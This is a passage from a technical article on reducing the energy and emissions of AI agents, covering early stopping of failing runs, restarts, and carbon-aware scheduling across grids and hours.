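2. For each check, they try several survival targets from 85 to 100%. Using one set of successful runs, they find the strictest threshold that meets each target with 95% confidence.
3. They simulate all 46,656 combinations of targets on a second set of runs, and keep those whose overall recall is at least two percentage points above the goal.
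4. They choose the combination that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the program stops nothing.

With a recall target of 90%, this saved 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B and 54.9% on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the best result for each task. The lowest saving across all six pairs of model and task was 24.7%. A 90% target allows the loss of one success in ten, about twice AgentStop's limit. With a 95% target, the two best savings fell to 45.0% and 41.5%, and the lowest was 13.6%.

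Guaranteeing a minimum recall requires testing the finished program on new data. Even if the program stops none of the successful runs in that test, it takes 59 successes to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, and 299 to show that it is at least 99%. The laptop coding agent would need about 1,590 runs to produce 299 successes, which would use 4.3 kWh.

The method works only where the operator can read the model's activations, so customers of Claude, GPT or Gemini can't use it. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, a version that used only behaviour (token probabilities, lengths and error messages) saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% goal, compared with 41.6% for the probe.

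Ruan and colleagues counted only generated tokens and did not measure energy, time or cost. Including input tokens would probably increase the saving, because stopping a run early avoids its last calls, which have the longest histories to process. Extracting activations from a working server would reduce the saving by an unknown amount. The serving software they suggest writes the activations to shared storage and currently has to switch off one of its methods for scheduling prefill.

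### Asking the agent whether it can finish

The simplest way to predict whether a run will fail is to ask the agent. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five large models. For each turn, it replayed the run up to that point and asked the same model how much of its budget it still needed. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering web-style research questions, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse.

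Stopping each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious, saving 28.2%, and 2.2% of its verdicts on successful runs were wrong. GPT-5.2 Instant saved 64.1%, but 6.6% of its verdicts on successful runs were wrong. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software-bug tasks and close to zero on the research questions, where many runs ended after about two turns.

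Models generally overestimate their chances of success. After using 60% of the budget on a run that would fail, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with token savings of up to 64%, unless a few very long runs account for most of the savings.

The larger problem is that the savings leave out the tokens an agent uses to assess whether its run is likely to fail. In the previous section's example, a short self-assessment with a cached history used between a tenth and just over a fifth of the energy of a revision round. Self-assessment after every turn might add a similar share to the energy of every run, including the successful ones. If failed runs take a third of the energy, halving their use saves 17% of the total, and the self-assessments could use up most or all of that saving. Self-assessment every fifth turn would use much less energy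 but find failures later.

Pham and colleagues also tried giving the FRAMES agent a tool to end its own run. The tool cut wasted energy by 17.1% and lost 6.5% of the successes, both worse than AgentStop's results.

The three main methods compare as follows.

| | AgentStop | Activation probes | BAGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Token probabilities, length, repetition | Internal activations | The agent's own verdict |
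| Access needed | Token probabilities | The model's internals | Ordinary prompts |
| Energy of a check | Under 0.01 mWh | Not measured | An extra model call, not counted |
| Saving | 15–20% of wasted energy | Up to 60.2% of all generated tokens | 28–64% of tokens in failed runs |
| Successes lost | Under 5% of successes | About 10% of successes | 1.6–4.2 percentage points |

The three methods' savings are measured in different units, so the method with the largest percentage is not necessarily the best. Only AgentStop's savings are based on metered energy. AgentStop is also the only method whose check is known to use almost no energy, which makes it the safest choice for someone running a capable open model at home. The probes look more powerful, but nobody has shown that they work on long coding runs.

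### Restarting with the partial work

A stopped run may contain useful work. Pham and colleagues suggest restarting from a saved point or passing the reasoning to a cheaper model, but they tested neither. Wang and Lyu's team tested a restart. After FailFast stops a run, the agent begins again with an empty history and can inspect, apply or ignore the code changes from the first attempt.

In the table, Qwen3.6-27B starts over each time the monitor stops a run. The monitor is set to stop either 10% or 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Token use is relative to one ordinary run per bug.

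| Method | Bugs fixed | Tokens | Tokens per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 66.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% target, from scratch | 67.2% | +18% | +17% |
| 10% target, with the old edits | 69.8% | +30% | +24% |
| 25% target, from scratch | 66.8% | +18% | +18% |
| 25% target, with the old edits | 71.8% | +44% | +33% |

The old edits help the agent, partly because they let it recover from false aborts. At the 25% target, the agent failed on 8.8% of the wrongly stopped bugs when it had its earlier edits, compared with 27.5% when it started from scratch. But restarting uses more energy than it saves. Each additional fix at the 25% target takes about as many tokens as eight ordinary runs. That may be worthwhile for important bugs, but stopping the run and leaving the task for a person or a stronger model is the better choice for saving energy.

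Warning the agent is riskier than restarting it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small, very accurate critic to predict failure, then either warned the agent or undid its last action. On questions that required several documents, these interventions lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, by at least 25 percentage points.

The earlier break-even rule for revising answers also applies to these interventions. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failing runs and disrupted about 56% of its successful ones, so they could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the full test confirmed a small gain of 2.8 percentage points.

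### New tasks and new models

A predictor trained on one kind of task may still rank runs well on another but stop far too many of them. StopLoss ranked GPT-5.6 Luna's runs about equally well on two benchmarks, yet the same threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on the first and 27.8% on the second. Successful runs were longer on the second benchmark, so they were checked more often and had more chances to cross the threshold.

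AgentStop transferred between two sets of web questions with only a modest loss of accuracy, but it did not transfer between the 30-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Pham and colleagues expect to retrain it for every new model. The researchers behind FailFast trained it on one model's runs, and it worked on three others after they reset its threshold for each. This may be because it uses what the agent did rather than the model's probabilities. Ruan and colleagues have not tested whether their probes work on new kinds of task. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate budgets, the models kept only 17 to 36% of their score on a different task.

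Retraining also uses energy, mostly to produce runs with known outcomes. If AgentStop needs 500 labelled coding runs and then saves a sixth of the energy of each new run, it takes about 3,000 new runs to save as much energy as those 500 used. An operator who already keeps logs with test results does not need to produce these labelled runs, and can replay the logs to see how many successful runs a predictor would have stopped.

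## Running agents when and where electricity is cleaner

Agents suit carbon scheduling because people often don't need the results at once, whereas chatbot users wait for each reply. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug at six in the evening may not look at the patch until morning. The agent's software can run the task at any time in between, or pause it halfway, because it stores the history as text and can send it to the model again later. Some customers already accept a delay for a discount. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a batch service that returns results within 24 hours at half price.

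Delaying a task until the grid is cleaner lowers its emissions but not its electricity use. A task that uses 500 Wh at midnight also uses 500 Wh at noon. Moving the task to another grid can raise its energy use, because the servers there don't have the agent's cached context.

The carbon intensity of electricity varies enough for timing to matter. In *Context Is Not Free*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared five-minute data for 2025 from Austria, Great Britain, Belgium and California. Within each region, the highest intensity was 2.7 to 5.9 times the lowest. Each region was the cleanest of the four between 13 and 32% of the time, so no single region was always the best choice.

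### How AgentDecarbonizer plans a run

The carbon-saving system AgentDecarbonizer runs alongside the OpenClaw agent. The user gives it a task and a deadline. For each 15-minute block, it decides whether the agent should run or wait and which grid the model should run on.

1. A small language model on the user's own computer, Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters, splits the task into phases and gives each a cautious time estimate. The total is the running time to reserve.
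2. A second program forecasts the carbon intensity of each grid up to the deadline.
3. A planner chooses the blocks and grids with the lowest expected emissions.
4. As the agent works, the system compares its progress with the plan, updates the time estimate and the forecasts, and plans the remaining blocks again.

Before the task starts, there is no cache to lose, so the planner simply picks the cleanest blocks. Once the agent is running, the planner adds a penalty for each change of grid, equal to the emissions from processing the stored context again. It finds the best plan by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from the best solutions to smaller ones:

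lowest carbon for k blocks, ending in grid r at time t = carbon of block k there + lowest earlier total, including the penalty if the grid changes

A one-hour task with a 24-hour deadline is divided into four 15-minute blocks, which can be scheduled across 96 time slots and four grids in about 850 million ways. The planner can choose among them in about 1,500 steps because it keeps only the best way of reaching each combination of block, slot and grid.

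Yan and colleagues prove that a planned task meets its deadline if the real running time is no longer than the estimate. If too little time remains, the agent runs immediately. Planning used little energy in their tests, at most 1.3 Wh, because it took 0.7 to 5.2 minutes on a Mac mini drawing about 15 W.

### When the cleaner grid loses

Moving an agent that is already running lowers emissions only when:

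(E + B) × carbon intensity of the new grid < E × carbon intensity of the old grid

Here E is the energy of the remaining work and B is the extra energy needed to rebuild the cache.

Suppose a coding agent in Great Britain has a stored history that, for simplicity, stays at 119,000 tokens. Great Britain's grid has a carbon intensity of 174 grams per kWh, and Finland's averages 68 grams, 61% less. By Yan and colleagues' token factors, each further call uses 25 Wh with a cache, and rebuilding the cache adds 191 Wh.

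| Calls left | Choice | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay in Great Britain | 100 Wh | 17.4 g |
| 4 | Move to Finland | 291 Wh | 19.8 g |
| 10 | Stay in Great Britain | 250 Wh | 43.5 g |
| 10 | Move to Finland | 441 Wh | 30.0 g |

With four calls left, the cleaner grid loses. With ten, moving cuts emissions by 31% but raises energy use by 76%.

The move breaks even after about five calls here, but that number depends on how much energy a cached token uses. OpenAI now charges 5% of the normal input price for cached input on some models, rather than 10%. If energy use followed the 5% price, the move would break even after nine calls. With the factors that Cho's team fitted to measured GPU energy, it would break even after three.

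Moving a single call to a cleaner grid is rarely worthwhile, because the new region has to reprocess the conversation history to rebuild the cache. For a chat turn with 4,000 tokens of history, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the new grid must be 68% cleaner for the move to reduce emissions. They built a router that accounts for the emissions from rebuilding the cache when it chooses a model, chip type and region for each turn. In simulations of real conversations, this router produced 16% less emissions than one that ignored the cache. On one set of conversations, both routers sent about 57% of queries to the cleanest region, but the new router reprocessed only 9% of the history tokens, compared with 28% for the other.

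The router also avoids moving a conversation if it would probably have to move it back at the next turn. Without this rule, emissions from conversations longer than 30 turns rose by 7.3%.

### How much the schedule saves

Yan and colleagues tested AgentDecarbonizer on 60 tasks, using OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. Because the tasks were fairly short, they combined them into six long workloads, one per task type. They recorded the runs once and replayed them in a simulator, using carbon data for February 2026 from Austria, California, Finland and Great Britain. The average carbon intensity of these grids in 2025 ranged from 68 to 208 grams per kWh.

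| Deadline | Saving against the average of the four grids | Saving against the cleanest grid at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 34.9% | 3.3% |
| 24 hours | 57.9% | 37.5% |

The 57.9% saving is measured against the weaker baseline, which is the average emissions from running the work on each of the four grids. Both rows of the table imply that choosing the cleanest grid at the start would alone save about 33% against that average. The scheduling therefore adds only about 2 percentage points with a three-hour deadline, but about 25 with a 24-hour deadline.

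The even simpler policy of running everything in Finland might do nearly as well over a whole year, and it needs no forecasts. On the 2025 averages, it would cut emissions by 56% compared with the four-grid average. In February 2026, however, California had the cleanest hours, and AgentDecarbonizer used it most. One month of data is not enough to show how often the schedule would beat always using Finland.

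The forecasts had an average error of 3.3% for the next hour and 16.3% for 24 hours ahead, but the savings were still close to those with perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity. All the workloads met their deadlines.

The energy figures behind these results are estimates based on token counts and prices. Errors in these estimates affect the percentage savings less than the emissions in grams, since doubling every token factor would double the emissions of every schedule but leave the percentage savings unchanged. Only the ratios between the factors affect the choice of grid.

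The simulator's assumption that a cache lasts 24 hours is more doubtful. It lets the agent pause for half a day and resume in the same grid without a penalty. OpenAI says the cache for GPT-5.4 typically lasts around 30 minutes, although it can last up to 24 hours. After a long pause in the middle of a task, the model would therefore often have to process the context again, which the planner doesn't count. Waiting before the first call avoids the problem. On newer models, customers can pay more to keep the discount on cached input for at least 12 hours, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that its servers will reuse the stored computation.

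### Choosing a grid at a commercial provider

The simulator also assumes the customer can send each call to any of the four grids. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users of GPT-5.4 can't do this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*, approved enterprise customers choose a region when they set up a project, mainly to control where their data goes. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on its recent models.

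Anthropic offers less choice of where a model runs. Its *Data residency* page lists two settings, "us" and "global", and "us" costs 10% more. Neither setting specifies a grid, and the United States includes both the Pacific Northwest, with its hydropower, and regions that burn a lot of coal.

Cloud companies give customers more control. Microsoft offers OpenAI models in up to 27 separate regions, so a customer could deploy in several and switch between them. But cloud companies often encourage customers to leave the choice of region to them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges about 10% less when it can send requests anywhere in the world, and Google Cloud recommends its global service for Claude models unless the customer has rules about where data may go.

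A customer who doesn't know where the model runs can't time the work well either, because the cleanest hour in California may be a dirty one in Finland. The provider can schedule the work better, since it knows which data centre holds the cache and how busy each one is. Today's batch services, which can take up to 24 hours to reply, don't solve this for agents, because each call needs the reply to the one before. If every call took 24 hours, the eight-call invoice repair from the opening section would take eight days.

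Google has scheduled its own flexible computing in this way for years. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021) describes a system that delays flexible jobs during high-carbon hours but aims to run them all within 24 hours. In one group of machines, it cut flexible work by about half during those hours, which lowered power by 8%. Average power in the highest-carbon hours was only 1 to 2% lower than on days when the system was off. Much of a data centre's work can't wait, so savings for the whole site are far smaller than for a single flexible task.

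### What one more kilowatt-hour emits

All the savings reported for AgentDecarbonizer are calculated from average carbon intensity, which is the total emissions of a grid's power plants divided by the electricity they produce. Marginal carbon intensity is the emissions from producing one more kilowatt-hour. The two can differ greatly, because most plants would run the same way with or without the agent.

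Moving work to an hour when the grid's average emissions per kWh are lower can increase total emissions. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from solar panels and half from coal at noon, and all of it from gas in the evening. With typical figures of 45 grams per kWh for solar, 820 for coal and 490 for gas, the average is about 430 grams at noon and 490 in the evening. If the grid is already using all the available sunshine, a coal plant has to supply any extra electricity at noon. Moving one kilowatt-hour of work from evening to noon then adds 330 grams, although comparing the averages would give a saving of about 60.

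The answer reverses if the grid has more solar power than it can use. Operators then switch some panels off, and extra demand at noon can use electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, tested this in *Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* with a detailed simulation of the 2023 Texas grid. They placed a 400-megawatt data centre at one of two sites and let it raise or lower its power by a fifth at different hours, without changing its total daily use. The table shows the change in grid-wide emissions, in thousands of tonnes of CO2 per year.

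| Signal the data centre follows | Northern site, with much wind power | Eastern site, with mostly coal and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Average carbon intensity | −10.9 | +8.8 |
| A commercial estimate of marginal intensity | −10.2 | −1.6 |
| Local electricity price | −20.8 | −6.3 |
| A signal chosen afresh each day | −42.9 | −18.9 |
| Best schedule found with full knowledge of the grid | −65.4 | −36.4 |

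Following average intensity raised emissions at the eastern site, so a company could report a smaller carbon footprint while causing more pollution. The result is more convincing because it counts against Google's own practice of following average intensity.

The local price worked better because a price near zero usually means the grid has wind or solar power to spare. On other days, the price barely indicated whether power came from coal or gas, and it was better to follow another signal or leave the load flat. Moving work between the two sites as well as in time increased the savings.

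The best schedule at the northern site saved only 5.8% of the data centre's own footprint, calculated from average intensity. A schedule that followed average intensity saved about 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with AgentDecarbonizer's 57.9%, since an agent can stop completely and move to another country. But they show that a schedule's calculated savings can be very different from the emissions it actually prevents.

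Marginal intensity is hard to use in place of average intensity because nobody can measure it directly. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), an early study of delaying computing work, used averages for this reason. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) found that average intensity followed a similar pattern on the same weekday a week apart, while estimates of marginal intensity varied widely. This variation makes it harder to plan a day ahead using marginal intensity.

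Researchers still disagree about how useful marginal emissions estimates are. In *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025), decisions guided by marginal emissions at each location were over 85% accurate compared with the actual reductions in a grid simulation. But Chen and colleagues point out that calculating these values requires data that grid operators often don't publish. Electricity Maps, a company that sells carbon data, stopped offering marginal figures in 2024. In *From power markets to reality*, it calls them unreliable and impossible to verify, though it has a commercial interest in the average figures it still sells.

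The safest option for an operator is to run agents where and when there is surplus wind or solar power. Where renewables are scarce, shifting demand to hours when it is usually low can favor plants that run around the clock, including coal plants. Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), in *Flexible data centers reduce power system*, found that flexible data centers lowered costs in every scenario but could raise emissions on grids with few renewables.

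The surplus wind power is also limited. One agent won't change which power plant meets the extra demand, but Chen and colleagues warn that several gigawatts of data centres following the same signal could use up the surplus and leave fossil-fuel plants to supply the rest.
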